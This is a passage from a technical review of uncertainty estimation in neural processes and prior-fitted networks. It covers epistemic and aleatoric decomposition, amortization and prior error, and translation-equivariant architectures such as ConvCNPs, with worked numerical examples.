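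Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, avoid simulation by measuring how much the prediction moved as the real context points came in. Let $g_k$ be the predicted probability of an event after $k$ points. In the basic version of their method, the epistemic variance after $n$ points is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n} k^2\,(g_k - g_{k-1})^2$$

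For 100 coin tosses that alternate between heads and tails, with a uniform prior on the coin's bias, the formula gives 0.0022 and the exact answer is 0.0024. With TabPFN, the coverage of the resulting intervals approached the intended level as the context grew.

The formula is unsuitable for queries far from the context. Under a squared-exponential kernel, context points barely change the prediction at a distant query, so the estimated epistemic variance there is close to zero when it should be the entire prior variance. Fortini and colleagues report higher epistemic uncertainty where data are sparse, but their result is for regions within the span of the context.

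### The conditioning gap

CNPs do not guarantee coherent updates either. *On the Conditioning Consistency Gap in Conditional Neural Processes* (Young, 2026) proposes measuring the problem by adding a context point and computing the KL divergence of the new prediction at a query from the old one.

Young derives a bound on this gap for a CNP with an averaging encoder, a linear decoder and a constant standard deviation $\sigma$. The new point has a weight of $1/(n+1)$ in the average. If no encoding is longer than $B_h$, the average can therefore move by at most $2B_h/(n+1)$. If $B_W$ bounds the decoder's weights, the predicted mean can move by at most $2B/(n+1)$, where $B = B_W B_h$. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the KL divergence is the squared difference of the means divided by $2\sigma^2$, so

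$$\text{gap} \le \frac{2B^2}{\sigma^2 (n+1)^2}$$

With $B = \sigma = 1$, the bound is 0.22 nats for two context points and 0.0002 for 100. Young constructs a CNP that reaches the bound and shows that the gap shrinks at the same rate for a broad class of nonlinear decoders. Young concludes that the inconsistency is negligible with more than about 50 context points and most serious with fewer than ten.

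This conclusion does not follow, because the gap measures how much a prediction changes, and coherent predictions change too. Young concedes in a remark that a gap of zero would mean ignoring new evidence, and that a Gaussian process also updates its predictions. In the first line family, if the new reading and the query are both at $x = 10$, the gap for exact Bayesian predictions averages 1.96 nats over the possible readings. This average is the mutual information between the new reading and the query's output, so it reflects the epistemic uncertainty that the reading can remove. In the second family, the average is zero.

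An incoherent network can also have a tiny gap. The network that adds 0.01 to its mean with every reading has a gap of 0.00005 nats per reading if its standard deviation is 1. The bound shows that a CNP of this kind makes small updates once its context is large, because of averaging. A test of coherence would have to average the updated predictions over the possible new readings and compare the result with the current prediction.

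### A single imagined reading

Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, need far less simulation. Their method picks an input $z$ (here an ordinary input, not a latent variable), samples an output $u$ from the model's prediction there, and adds the pair to the context. It then measures the remaining variance at the query and averages this over many samples of $u$. An extra reading can remove ignorance but not noise, so for a coherent model the average is never below the aleatoric variance:

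$$\text{aleatoric variance} \le \min_z\ \mathbb{E}_{u}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, \mathcal{D} \cup \{(z, u)\})\big]$$

Subtracting this upper bound from the total variance gives a lower bound on the epistemic variance. The table shows this method applied to the query at $x = 10$ in the first line family, where the correct epistemic variance is 0.99.

| Input of the imagined reading | Remaining variance | Lower bound on epistemic variance |
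|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

In the second family, the remaining variance is 1.00 for every choice of input, and the lower bound is zero. The method therefore distinguishes the two families if the network responds to the imagined reading as an exact Bayesian model would.

Jayasekera and colleagues applied it to large language models that received a small data set as text. The order of the examples affects these models' predictions, so the researchers averaged predictions over several random orders. They also rejected any imagined input for which the averaged updated prediction differed too much from the original one. They note that passing this check is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian behavior.

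On simple regression and classification problems with 15 examples, the estimated epistemic uncertainty was lowest near the examples and grew with distance from them. The researchers also tested whether it could guide repeated choices among five buttons with unknown success rates. They measured average regret, which is how far the expected reward fell short of the best button's. In one setting, regret was 0.050 with the epistemic variance and 0.076 with the total variance. In another, the total variance did better, with a regret of 0.035 against 0.068.

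The method was unreliable at detecting unfamiliar questions. The test gave the model examples from one of three question-answering data sets, then used its uncertainty to distinguish new questions from that set from questions in another. Epistemic uncertainty had a higher AUROC than total uncertainty in four of the six pairings, but its AUROC was below 0.5 in three, meaning that unfamiliar questions tended to get lower epistemic uncertainty than familiar ones.

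## Errors that the predicted variance leaves out

Suppose a network has learned the noisy straight lines through the origin perfectly. From a single reading of 1 at $x = 1$, it predicts 9.90 ± 1.00 at $x = 10$. If the true function is instead $y = x^2$, the context point is still (1, 1), so the prediction is the same, but the true value at $x = 10$ is 100, which is 90 standard deviations from the predicted mean.

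A second reading improves the prediction but makes the error bar more misleading. At $x = 2$ the parabola has the value 4, where the network predicted 1.98 ± 0.22. Exact updating then gives a slope of 1.80, and the prediction at $x = 10$ becomes 17.96 ± 0.46. The true value is now 179 standard deviations from the prediction, because under this prior a second reading narrows the error bar whatever value the reading has.

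A Gaussian process that returns to its prior far from the data does no better. With a squared-exponential kernel of variance 1 and length scale 1, it predicts about 0 ± 1 at $x = 10$, which is 100 standard deviations from the true value. A prior standard deviation of 50 would have put the true value within two standard deviations of the prediction, but a modeler with only a single reading of 1 has no reason to choose it.

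### The terms of the deployment error

Hülskamp and colleagues split the error of a PFN in use into five terms. They start from its excess loss, the amount by which its average log loss exceeds that of an oracle that knows every true function and is uncertain only about the noise. Let $\lambda$ be the share of real tasks that the training prior can produce, however rarely. Then

$$\text{excess loss} = \text{coverage} + \lambda\,(\text{context} + \text{amortization} + \text{transport}) + (1 - \lambda)\,\text{off-support}$$

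*Context error* is the loss that remains even with exact Bayesian updating, because the context set is finite. It equals the mutual information between the output and the unknown function, so it is epistemic uncertainty expressed as log loss. For the straight lines, with a query at $x = 10$, it is 2.30 nats after one reading at $x = 1$ and 1.52 nats after a second reading at $x = 2$. An ideal network's variance reflects only this error term.

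*Amortization error* is the KL divergence of the network's prediction from the exact posterior predictive distribution, averaged over tasks from the training prior. It is the only term that the training objective targets. If a network predicts the right mean at $x = 10$ but a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1.00, its amortization error at that query is 0.81 nats. A user who sees only the 0.5 cannot tell that it is too small.

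The other three terms make up the *prior error*, which comes from differences between real tasks and training tasks.

*Transport error* arises when the prior can produce the real tasks but in the wrong proportions. The training slopes have a standard deviation of 1, so a slope of 30 is possible in principle but never occurs in practice. After a reading of 30 at $x = 1$, the ideal network predicts 297 ± 1 at $x = 10$, where the line reaches 300. If all the real slopes were close to 30, the excess loss at this query would average 6.7 nats instead of 2.3, a transport error of 4.4. Wrong proportions can also be harmless, since the term is negative if the real tasks are mostly ones that the network predicts well.

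*Coverage error* is the KL divergence between the true function's outputs and those of the closest function that the prior can produce. For the parabola, with inputs spread evenly from 1 to 10, the closest line has a slope of 7.5 and is off by 25 at $x = 10$. Because the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1, the coverage error is about 6,900 nats. The term compares only functions, so a function that the prior can produce has no coverage error, even on inputs unlike any in training.

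*Off-support error* compares the network with that closest function on tasks or context sizes that have zero probability under the prior. It can be negative even when the network's prediction is poor. At $x = 10$, the network misses the parabola by 90 and the closest line misses it by only 25. But the network's log loss is about 4,100 nats, compared with about 31,000 for the line, because the network's error bar is ten times as wide.

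The term can also be negative for a better reason, when a network has learned more than its training prior contains. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on a limited number of linear functions. With up to about 64 functions, the network behaved like a Bayesian who considered only those functions possible, and could not predict new ones. Above roughly 3,000, it behaved much as if it had trained on an unlimited number and could predict new linear functions. To do so, it had to depart from the Bayes-optimal predictions for its own training tasks.

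*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar transition with a different measure of diversity, and also in nonlinear problems. In the linear experiments, the new tasks belonged to the same family as the training tasks, so the results give little reason to expect that a model trained on lines would generalize to parabolas.

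A network can also reproduce the mistakes of its prior. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, trained a PFN on sine curves of a single frequency, then gave it points from a sine curve of a different frequency. The network predicted a flat line, which closely matched the exact posterior. More training would not have helped, because the error came from the prior.

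### How closely trained networks match the exact posterior

Measuring amortization error directly requires the exact posterior predictive distribution. This cannot feasibly be computed for the priors behind TabPFN and TabICL, which generate data using hidden variables and random graphs. Hülskamp and colleagues therefore used a simpler prior, in which a small random neural network with four inputs determined the labels. In one version, the inputs came from TabICL's table generator. They trained new networks with the TabICLv2 architecture on this prior. As a reference, they ran 24 long MCMC chains for each task, and the tasks had context sizes from 4 to 4,096.

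The networks came very close to the reference, although MCMC remained slightly better. The remaining error was concentrated on a few inputs, mostly near the boundary between the two classes. With 1,024 or more context points, a tenth of the inputs accounted for over 80% of it. With 4,096 points, the largest network's prediction lay outside the range of all 24 chains for over a third of the inputs, partly because the network was too cautious where the reference was confident.

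These errors did not show up in average calibration, which was almost perfect for both the network and the reference with 64 or more context points. Good average calibration therefore does not show that the error bars for individual queries are right.

In a regression version of the test, the gap at intermediate context sizes came almost entirely from tasks with little noise, where the exact posterior narrows quickly. The network's median was further from the true function, but its error bars were also wider, so they partly accounted for its inaccuracy.

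Hülskamp and colleagues also multiplied the test inputs by 1.5, 2 or 3 and drew the labels from the same prior as before. There was no coverage error, and the exact posterior was still the right target. But the gap between the network and MCMC grew with the multiplier at every context size of 64 or more.

Latent neural processes have their own sources of amortization error. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (Young, 2026) compares them with exact Gaussian processes. Unlike a Gaussian process's variance, a latent neural process's variance depends on the context outputs, because the model encodes them. When Young resampled the outputs for a trained model and kept the inputs fixed, the predicted variance should have stayed the same. Instead, it varied about as much with 1,000 context points as with five.

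The fixed size of the encoding vector is another source of error. Young's bound on this error shrinks very quickly as the vector's size increases if the functions are smooth, and more slowly if they are rough.

Averaging the encodings loses further information. In one of Young's examples, context inputs at 0.10 and 0.90 have the same average encoding as inputs at 0.45 and 0.55. The correct variance of the latent variable is 0.30 for the first pair and 0.94 for the second, but the model has to predict the same variance for both. Averaging the products of the encoding's components, instead of the components themselves, largely solves this problem. With 500 context points, it reduced the resulting error from 0.0014 to 0.00003 nats.

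Young recommends predicting the variance from the context inputs alone, but only for networks that imitate a Gaussian process with a known kernel. If the training functions come from several kernels, a network that ignores the context outputs loses information that helps identify the right one.

### Disagreement between separately trained networks

Some amortization error might remain in a PFN even though a program can generate unlimited training tasks. Hülskamp and colleagues distinguish three possible causes: training on too few data sets (*estimation error*), a network that cannot represent the exact posterior (*approximation error*) and an optimizer that stops at an imperfect solution (*optimization error*). They trained groups of four small networks that differed only in their random seeds and training data, and varied the number $M$ of training data sets.

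The estimation error fell roughly in proportion to $1/M$, as theory predicts. Disagreement between the networks also fell quickly at first but leveled off beyond about 10,000 data sets. From there to the largest $M$, the share of predictions on which two TabICLv2 networks chose different classes fell only from 9.1% to 7.6%. For nanoTabPFN, a small reimplementation of TabPFN, it fell from 6.7% to 3.7%. Increasing the network size from 1.5 million to 9 million weights slightly reduced disagreement on real data sets, from 7.5% to 5.9%. The leveling off suggests that separate training runs reach different solutions, and that more data does not make those solutions converge.

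Disagreement reveals only part of the amortization error. Write $p$ for the exact posterior predictive distribution, $q_k$ for the prediction of network $k$ and $\bar q$ for the average prediction of $K$ networks. Then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_k) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \bar q)}_{\text{shared error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\Big[\log \bar q(y) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log q_k(y)\Big]}_{\text{gain from averaging}}$$

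Suppose the exact probability that a patient needs a transfusion is 0.8. If two networks predict 0.9 and 0.7, their errors average 0.035 nats, and averaging the predictions removes this error. If both predict 0.9, each has an error of 0.044 nats, but they agree perfectly, so averaging changes nothing.

The prior error can go undetected in the same way. A context point at (1, 1) with a query at $x = 10$ is ordinary for networks trained on straight lines, so well-trained networks will all predict about 9.90 ± 1.00. Their agreement gives no evidence about whether the function is a parabola. The second reading, at (2, 4), makes the context so improbable under the training prior that training hardly constrains the predictions, and the networks may start to differ.

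Averaging still improved predictions on real data. Hülskamp and colleagues tested ensembles of four or eight TabICLv2 networks on 30 classification data sets from TabArena, a benchmark for tabular data. The networks had been trained on tables with 1,024 rows. With 1,000 context rows, the ensembles improved the average log-likelihood by 1.7–3.1% over their average member, depending on network size. With 10,000 rows, well beyond the training range, they improved it by 1.8–2.7%. Other ways of averaging over weights helped less. A variational method improved on its own single network by 0.2–2.5% within the training range and did not help beyond it.

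The gain persisted in full-size models with 27.5 million weights. An ensemble of eight beat its average member on all 38 classification and all 13 regression data sets in TabArena. In another benchmark, the average gain in log-likelihood for classification was 0.8% after each of three training stages, although the individual networks kept improving. An ensemble of four achieved about 85% of the gain from eight. The ensemble of eight matched the official TabICLv2 model to within statistical uncertainty, but its predictions took eight times as much computation as a single network's.

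The full-size networks also disagreed more outside the range of their training prior. The epistemic part of the ensemble's entropy had a median of 0.0011 nats on 30 data sets within the range and 0.0043 nats on 38 outside it. The share of conflicting class predictions rose from 1.0% to 2.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 38 data sets, 33 counted as outside the range because they had too many features, rows or classes. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how much the networks disagree on tables of ordinary size that follow an unfamiliar rule, as in the parabola case.

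Fortini and colleagues object to using ensembles for this purpose, arguing that differences between networks describe uncertainty about the trained model, whereas users want to know what remains uncertain about the task. Hülskamp and colleagues reply that these uncertainties are separate and both affect the prediction. The reply seems right, because two networks that give different answers to the same query cannot both match the exact posterior. A user would need both estimates, and even then the prior error might be left out.

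### Bias that looks like noise

Prior error can also distort the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a model may allow only straight lines through the origin but estimate the noise from the data. Many readings of the parabola between $x = 1$ and $x = 10$ determine the best slope almost exactly, so the model's epistemic uncertainty is close to zero. The readings still deviate from the line by 11.7 (root mean square), and the model counts this deviation as noise, although the true noise level is 0.1.

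Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* that any method that does not account for bias overestimates aleatoric uncertainty and underestimates epistemic uncertainty. They add that existing methods capture only some of the sources of variance, and that different methods capture different ones.

A reply, *Can we trust our models?* (2026), concerns models that predict a distribution over class probabilities. It proves that if the spread of this distribution is calibrated, the spread cannot also encode the bias, but it argues that such models can still be trusted locally. Jiménez and colleagues define bias as the distance from the true probability at a given input, whereas the reply averages over inputs for which the model makes the same prediction. This average can be small even if the model is badly wrong about an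 unusual input, so the reply does not remove the problem for queries far from the data.

According to Hülskamp and colleagues, nobody yet knows how to measure the prior error of a PFN. Zhao, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior*. They recovered or reconstructed the programs that generated the training tasks of four models, then measured how well those tasks covered the data sets in two benchmarks. The priors differed substantially, and models generally predicted better where their prior gave more coverage. But most of this association came from the model with the broadest coverage, and it largely disappeared after the researchers subtracted each model's average. Differences in architecture or training could explain the association just as well.

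### When the query itself counts as evidence

When a prior links the features to the rule that generates the labels, as common PFN priors do, a query's features alone can change the prediction. Suppose the training prior contains two equally common kinds of hospital. In one kind, 80% of patients are elderly and 30% of all patients have a disease. In the other, 20% are elderly and 10% have the disease. Within each hospital, age has no effect on the risk. Without any context, the average risk is 20%. But an elderly patient probably comes from the first kind of hospital, so the exact Bayesian prediction for that patient is 26%. For a younger patient, it is 14%.

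Kobialka and colleagues call a prior *separable* if it has no such link. Mixing several kinds of generator, as TabPFN and TabICL do, breaks separability if the generators differ in both their features and their rules.

For a query $x$ and a context set $\mathcal{D}$, the query's features change the predicted probability of a label $y$ by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(p(y \mid x),\ p(x)\big)}{\mathbb{E}[p(x)]}$$

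The covariance and the expectation are over the tasks that are plausible given $\mathcal{D}$, and $p(x)$ is the probability density of the query's features under each task. The change is large if the tasks that make this query likely agree on its label and other plausible tasks predict a different one. In the hospital example, the change is 6 percentage points for the elderly patient.

Kobialka and colleagues tested whether trained networks make this adjustment. They trained TabICL networks from scratch on a prior with only 36 possible tasks, few enough to calculate the exact predictions. With two context points, the networks' predictions closely matched the exact ones, including the effect of the query's features. Comparing the networks with a reference that ignored this effect would have overstated the amortization error by a factor of about 95. The MCMC comparison by Hülskamp and colleagues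 avoided this problem because their simplified prior was separable.

The adjustment can improve predictions if real data have the same links between features and rules. Kobialka and colleagues trained a model that could also use rows without labels as evidence about the task. On 150 real data sets with 16 to 96 labeled rows, it raised average accuracy from 72.6% to 73.3%.

As the context grows, the effect of the query's features disappears for typical queries and the predictions approach the correct ones, provided the prior includes the true task. If the prior is wrong, a large context can lead the model to put nearly all its probability on a bad rule. Bayesian updating favors the task that best explains the whole table, including the features, so it may favor a task that fits the features better but predicts the labels worse.

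Kobialka and colleagues prove that this loss has no upper limit. In a version of their example, the feature and the label are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the prior contains only two tasks. Task A has the right label distribution but puts the feature's mean at 10.1, while Task B has the right feature distribution but puts the label's mean at 10. Task B fits the table as a whole slightly better, so with enough rows the posterior concentrates on it. The model then predicts labels of 10 ± 1 when they are 0 ± 1, even though Task A would have given the correct distribution.

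With a separable prior, the posterior would settle on the best available rule for the labels, whatever the features looked like. Designers could make the prior separable by generating the features and the labels with two independent mechanisms, but the model could then no longer learn from unlabeled rows. In Bayesian optimization, a PFN with a non-separable prior wrongly treats the algorithm's choice of inputs as evidence about the function. Kobialka and colleagues do not yet know whether these effects help or hurt the PFNs in general use, because many of their priors are not public and a fair comparison would require retraining each model on a separable version of its prior.

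## Queries outside the input range used in training

Suppose a hospital trains a neural process on curves from the first 12 hours after admission, then uses it for a patient with readings from hours 40 to 45 and a query at hour 48. The patient's curve may be ordinary, and the query is only three hours after the last reading, but all these times are outside the training range. This makes no difference to a Gaussian process with a constant mean and a squared-exponential kernel, because the kernel depends only on the gaps between inputs, but an ordinary neural process can fail badly.

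### Why ordinary encoders fail in a new region

The encoder of a CNP receives each input as a plain number. It learns in training how to encode a reading of 1.2 at hour 5, but no training example constrains its output for a reading of 1.2 at hour 45, and nothing in the architecture links the two. A network with ReLU activations is piecewise linear, so beyond the training range it eventually continues in a straight line, and its outputs can grow far beyond their usual size. The decoder then receives an average encoding and a query value that are both unlike any in training. It computes the mean and the variance from these inputs, so the variance is no more reliable than the mean.

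Attention has the same weakness, because its weights also depend on the raw inputs. In the simplest case, the networks that compute the weights return their inputs unchanged, so that $a(x) = x$ and $k_i = x_i$. With context inputs at −1 and 1 and a query at 0, each context point gets a weight of 0.5. If all three inputs increase by 4, the context inputs are 3 and 5 and the query is 4. The products $a(x)\,k_i$ are then 12 and 20, so the point at 5 gets 99.97% of the weight, although both points are still equally close to the query. Training would correct this fault only within the training range.

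Designers could randomly shift the training curves to cover a wider range of inputs. The network would then have to learn from examples that the same rule applies everywhere, which takes more data and more weights than building this into the network.

### Encoding the context as a function

In *Convolutional Conditional Neural Processes*, Gordon, Bruinsma and colleagues (2019) built a translation-equivariant CNP, in which shifting all the inputs shifts the predictions by the same amount. A standard CNP summarizes its context set as a vector, but Bruinsma (2022) explains in a doctoral thesis with the same title that there is no natural way to shift a vector by, say, 2.7 hours. Moving its entries along works only for whole numbers of places, and adding 2.7 to every entry has no obvious counterpart for inputs with two coordinates. A function of time can be shifted by any amount, so the convolutional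 CNP (ConvCNP) encodes the context set as a function.

The encoder places a bell-shaped bump at each context input and adds up the bumps. It does so twice. In the *density channel* $h_0$, every bump has height 1. In the *data channel* $h_1$, the height of each bump is the observed output:

$$h_0(t) = \sum_i \psi(t - x_i), \qquad h_1(t) = \sum_i y_i\,\psi(t - x_i), \qquad \psi(d) = e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$$

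Training also adjusts the width $\ell$. Suppose a patient's value is 2 at hour 3 and 0 at hour 5, and $\ell$ is one hour. At hour 4, both channels equal 1.21. At hour 5, the density channel is 1.14 and the data channel is 0.27. The reading of 0 adds nothing to the data channel, so without the density channel the model could not distinguish it from a missing reading.

Gordon and colleagues then divide the data channel by the density channel, which gives a local average of the readings (1.00 at hour 4 and 0.24 at hour 5). They found that this division helped when input spacing varied a lot.

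Next, the model evaluates both channels on an evenly spaced grid that covers the context and the queries, and passes the values through a convolutional network. The network computes each output from a window of neighboring grid values, using the same weights at every position. Finally, the model places a smooth bump at each grid point, scaled by the network's output there, and takes the mean and standard deviation at the query from the resulting curves.

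The convolutional network does not receive the clock time as an input. If the readings and the query all occur 40 hours later, the bumps and the grid move with them, and the mean and error bar at the query stay approximately the same. Differences arise because a shift by a fraction of the grid spacing changes the grid values slightly, and because the network fills in zeros beyond the ends of the grid. Foong and colleagues used 64 grid points per unit of input and found that the zeros caused no problems in practice.

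The window also determines the network's predictions far from the data. If the window contains no context points, the network gives roughly the same output as for an empty context set. Foong and colleagues included empty context sets in training so that their network could learn a suitable default. This resembles a Gaussian process's return to its prior, except that the default comes from the training functions.

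### The representation theorem

The ConvCNP's simple encoder does not limit which translation-equivariant predictions the model can make. Gordon and colleagues prove that any continuous, translation-equivariant rule that turns a context set into a prediction function and ignores the order of the points can be written as a sum of bumps followed by a translation-equivariant map from functions to functions. Conversely, every rule of this form has these properties.

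The theorem assumes a limit on how many readings can share the same input. With one reading per input, the density and data channels are enough. With up to $K$ readings, the encoder also needs channels for $y^2$ through $y^K$. For example, readings of 1 and 3 at the same hour have the same sum as two readings of 2, but the sums of their squares are 10 and 8.

In theory, the convolutional encoder also avoids Young's limit on encoders with a fixed output size, because the number of channels depends on how often inputs repeat, not on the size of the context set. In practice, the grid is finite, so readings much closer together than the grid spacing blur together.

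Bruinsma points out that the encoder contains no neural network, so all the learning takes place in the map from functions to functions, which convolutional networks are well suited to approximate. Like Young's theorems, this theorem describes only what a model can represent and doesn't establish what it will learn in training.

The ConvCNP's design improved results even within the training range. On sawtooth waves, a ConvCNP with 6,537 weights had a log-likelihood of 1.43, compared with −0.16 for an attentive model with 149,250 weights. On simulated telescope measurements of objects with changing brightness, a ConvCNP had a log-likelihood of 1.31, compared with −0.34 for the Gaussian processes from a winning competition entry. The squared errors in this second comparison were similar, so the ConvCNP's advantage came from better uncertainty estimates.

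### Moving the context and the queries together

Gordon and colleagues illustrated range shift with plots in which the ConvCNP's predictions remained good and the attentive model's did not. Foong and colleagues measured the difference. They trained every model on inputs between −2 and 2, then moved both the context and the queries to the interval from 2 to 6. The test context sets had at most ten points. They also added a latent variable to the ConvCNP to create the convolutional neural process (ConvNP), which can sample coherent functions.

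The table gives log-likelihoods before and after the move. The Matérn functions are fairly rough samples from a Gaussian process, and the weakly periodic ones repeat with gradual changes.

| Model | Matérn | Weakly periodic | Sawtooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNP | −0.58 → −0.58 | −1.02 → −1.03 | 2.30 → 2.29 |
| ConvCNP | −0.88 → −0.87 | −1.19 → −1.19 | 1.15 → 1.11 |
| Attentive, trained on log-likelihood | −0.73 → −1.39 | −1.14 → −1.35 | 0.09 → −0.17 |
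| Attentive, trained on variational objective | −0.96 → −1.48 | −1.37 → −1.66 | 0.20 → −0.30 |
| Exact Gaussian process, each query separately | −0.84 → −0.84 | −1.17 → −1.17 | not applicable |

The ConvNP can score higher than the last row because it predicts the queries jointly. An exact joint prediction scores much higher still, at 1.22 on the Matérn functions.

For the Matérn and weakly periodic functions, the prior at any single input is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A model that ignored the context and always predicted this prior would score −1.42. After the move, the attentive models did little better than that, or worse, so the context had become almost useless to them. (The scores of the latent models are lower bounds, so the true values may be somewhat higher.)

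The convolutional models' results hardly changed outside the training range. This confirms that the approximations in the grid are harmless, but the architecture already guaranteed that the results would otherwise stay the same. The test functions were also built to have the same statistical properties everywhere, so the result does not show how the models perform on functions whose properties vary with the input.

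### Moving only the queries

In another test, the context stayed between −2 and 2 and the queries ranged from −4 to −2 and from 2 to 4. Translation equivariance gives no guarantee here because the gap between a query and a context point could reach six units, whereas it never exceeded four in training. The patient with readings from hours 0 to 5 and a query at hour 48 is a more extreme case, since 12-hour training curves contain no 43-hour gaps, whatever the starting time.

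On functions from a Gaussian process with two length scales and a little noise, the ConvCNP scored −1.73, very close to the best possible score for predicting each point separately (−1.72). Ignoring the context would have given −1.77, which is only slightly worse, because most of these queries were too far from the data for the context to help much. The test therefore mainly showed that the model's error bars returned to a suitable width away from the data.

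On the weakly periodic functions, the ConvNP scored −1.24 and the attentive model −1.34 when both were trained on the log-likelihood. With the variational objective, the attentive model was slightly ahead (−1.46 against −1.51). The convolutional model's advantage was much smaller than when the context points were also moved outside the training range. On sawtooth waves, where a few points can in principle determine the rest of the curve, the ConvCNP scored 0.27, far below its 1.15 within the training range.

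The density of the context points can also fall outside the training range. For example, the context set may grow larger during autoregressive sampling than any set used in training. Bruinsma notes that for a ConvCNP the density of the points matters, not their total number, so sampling a curve very finely may cause problems even though a curve's length does not in itself.

### Rainfall and handwritten digits

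Foong and colleagues also tested the ConvNP on daily rainfall. They trained it on data from central Europe and made predictions for regions to the west, east and south. For comparison, they fitted a separate Gaussian process to each test task and dropped the roughly 10% of tasks on which it did worst, which favored the Gaussian process.

| Region | ConvNP, log-likelihood | Gaussian process, log-likelihood |
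|---|---|---|
| Central (training) | 4.47 | 3.33 |
| West | 4.55 | 3.65 |
| East | 5.07 | 4.07 |
| South | 4.65 | 3.34 |

The two methods had similar squared errors except in the south, where the ConvNP was better. Most of the ConvNP's advantage came from its error bars. The Gaussian process tended to be overconfident when it had few points to fit, and its samples often contained negative rainfall.

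This was a mild test of range shift, since neither model scored lower in the new regions than in the old one. The ConvNP also received elevation and temperature at each location, and equivariance to changes in position does not help if the relation between temperature and rain is different elsewhere.

In a harsher test, models trained on images of single handwritten digits were tested on larger canvases with two digits. The ConvNP had a log-likelihood of 4.58 and the attentive model −10.8. The attentive model defaulted to reconstructing a single digit, whatever the context pixels showed. The ConvNP also had difficulty when the context pixels differed strongly from those in training, a problem that translation equivariance does not address.

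In a similar test by Gordon and colleagues, a ConvCNP with a small window scored 1.18 and a larger version with a wide window scored 0.86, although the larger one was better on ordinary digit images. The researchers suspect that the zeros beyond the edge of the image cause this. If the window is wide enough to reach the edge, the network can infer each pixel's position and learn that digits usually appear in the center, which improves its predictions for centered digits but worsens them for digits elsewhere in the image.

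### When equivariance misleads

Translation equivariance is the right property for a *stationary* process, one whose statistical properties are the same everywhere along the axis. Foong and colleagues prove that exact Bayesian predictions are translation equivariant if the process is stationary. A designer who chooses a convolutional architecture makes much the same assumption as a modeler who chooses a kernel that depends only on the gap between inputs.

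A translation-equivariant model assumes that the same patterns hold at all times, and hospital data may well violate this assumption. In the first hours, a patient's blood values may reflect emergency treatment that has worn off by the second day. An equivariant model trained on the first 12 hours would still predict the early pattern at hour 48, with the same narrow error bars as at hour 8. The convolutional network receives the same numbers at both hours, so no check on its internal activity could detect that the clock time is new. The designer would have to monitor the inputs separately.

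The straight lines through the origin are another violation, because their spread grows with distance from the origin. After a reading of 1 at $x = 1$, the correct prediction at $x = 10$ is 9.90 ± 1.00. After a reading of 1 at $x = 101$, the correct prediction at $x = 110$ is 1.09 ± 0.15. An equivariant model must make the same prediction in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one of them.

Without any context points, an equivariant model must also predict the same mean and error bar at every input, so it cannot represent, for example, that most patients' fevers peak on the second day. Designers can relax the symmetry by giving the network information about absolute position, but the network then depends on inputs that may fall outside the training range.

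The grid limits the approach to inputs with few dimensions. With 64 points per unit, a range of six units needs 384 grid points in one dimension and about 57 million in three. Convolutional models therefore suit time series, maps and images. A grid is impossible for a table of patient records with 20 columns.

### Transformers that use offsets and frequencies

A transformer can be translation equivariant without a grid if its attention depends on the differences between inputs instead of the inputs themselves. Ashman and coworkers introduced such a model in 2024. In *Spectral Transformer Neural Processes* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026), it scored 2.70 on sawtooth waves, compared with 1.94 for a ConvCNP and −0.16 for a plain transformer neural process. However, the model has to process an offset for every pair of points, and it ran out of memory on images of 64 by 64 pixels even with eight large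 GPUs.

Equivariance alone does not reveal that a function repeats. Chen and colleagues therefore estimate from the context how strongly each frequency $\omega$ is present:

$$a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)\cos(\omega x_i), \qquad b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)\sin(\omega x_i), \qquad E = a^2 + b^2$$

A small network groups the frequencies into a few bands, weighted by their strength $E$. The model samples frequencies from these bands and gives the transformer the sine and cosine of each input at those frequencies. Inputs separated by a whole number of periods then have similar sine and cosine values, even when they are far apart.

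On periodic functions, the spectral model scored 1.12, compared with 0.44 for the best alternative and −0.35 for the plain transformer. Making the plain transformer eight times larger did not help. In example plots that extend beyond the training range, the spectral model continued sawtooth and periodic curves more accurately than a convolutional model and a translation-equivariant transformer did.

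The spectral model as a whole is not translation equivariant. Chen and colleagues prove the property only for the sine and cosine features, with the sampled frequencies held fixed. The model also passes the raw inputs to an ordinary network, which can still fail in a new region. Like the periodic kernel that D'Angelo and Henning studied, the frequency features help outside the training data only if the function keeps repeating there.

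### Preserving distances in the encoder

A translation-equivariant model treats a new input region like the one it was trained on. *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (Venkataramanan and Denzler, 2025) instead aims for a model whose uncertainty rises when a query is far from the data. An ordinary encoder can prevent this through *feature collapse*, in which very different inputs get almost the same encoding. The model may then be unable to distinguish an unfamiliar image from a familiar one.

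They therefore train an encoder $h$ that should roughly preserve distances, so that for some positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$

$$L_1\,\|x - x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x) - h(x')\| \;\le\; L_2\,\|x - x'\|$$

To encourage this, they add a penalty on the singular values of each layer's weight matrix, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches distances in different directions. If $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest of these in a layer, the penalty is

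$$\sum_{\text{layers}} \max(0,\ \lambda_1 - \sigma_{\min})^2 + \max(0,\ \sigma_{\max} - \lambda_2)^2$$

with $\lambda_1 = 0.1$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$ in the main experiments. The attention weights then depend on distances between the encodings, which have $d$ dimensions:

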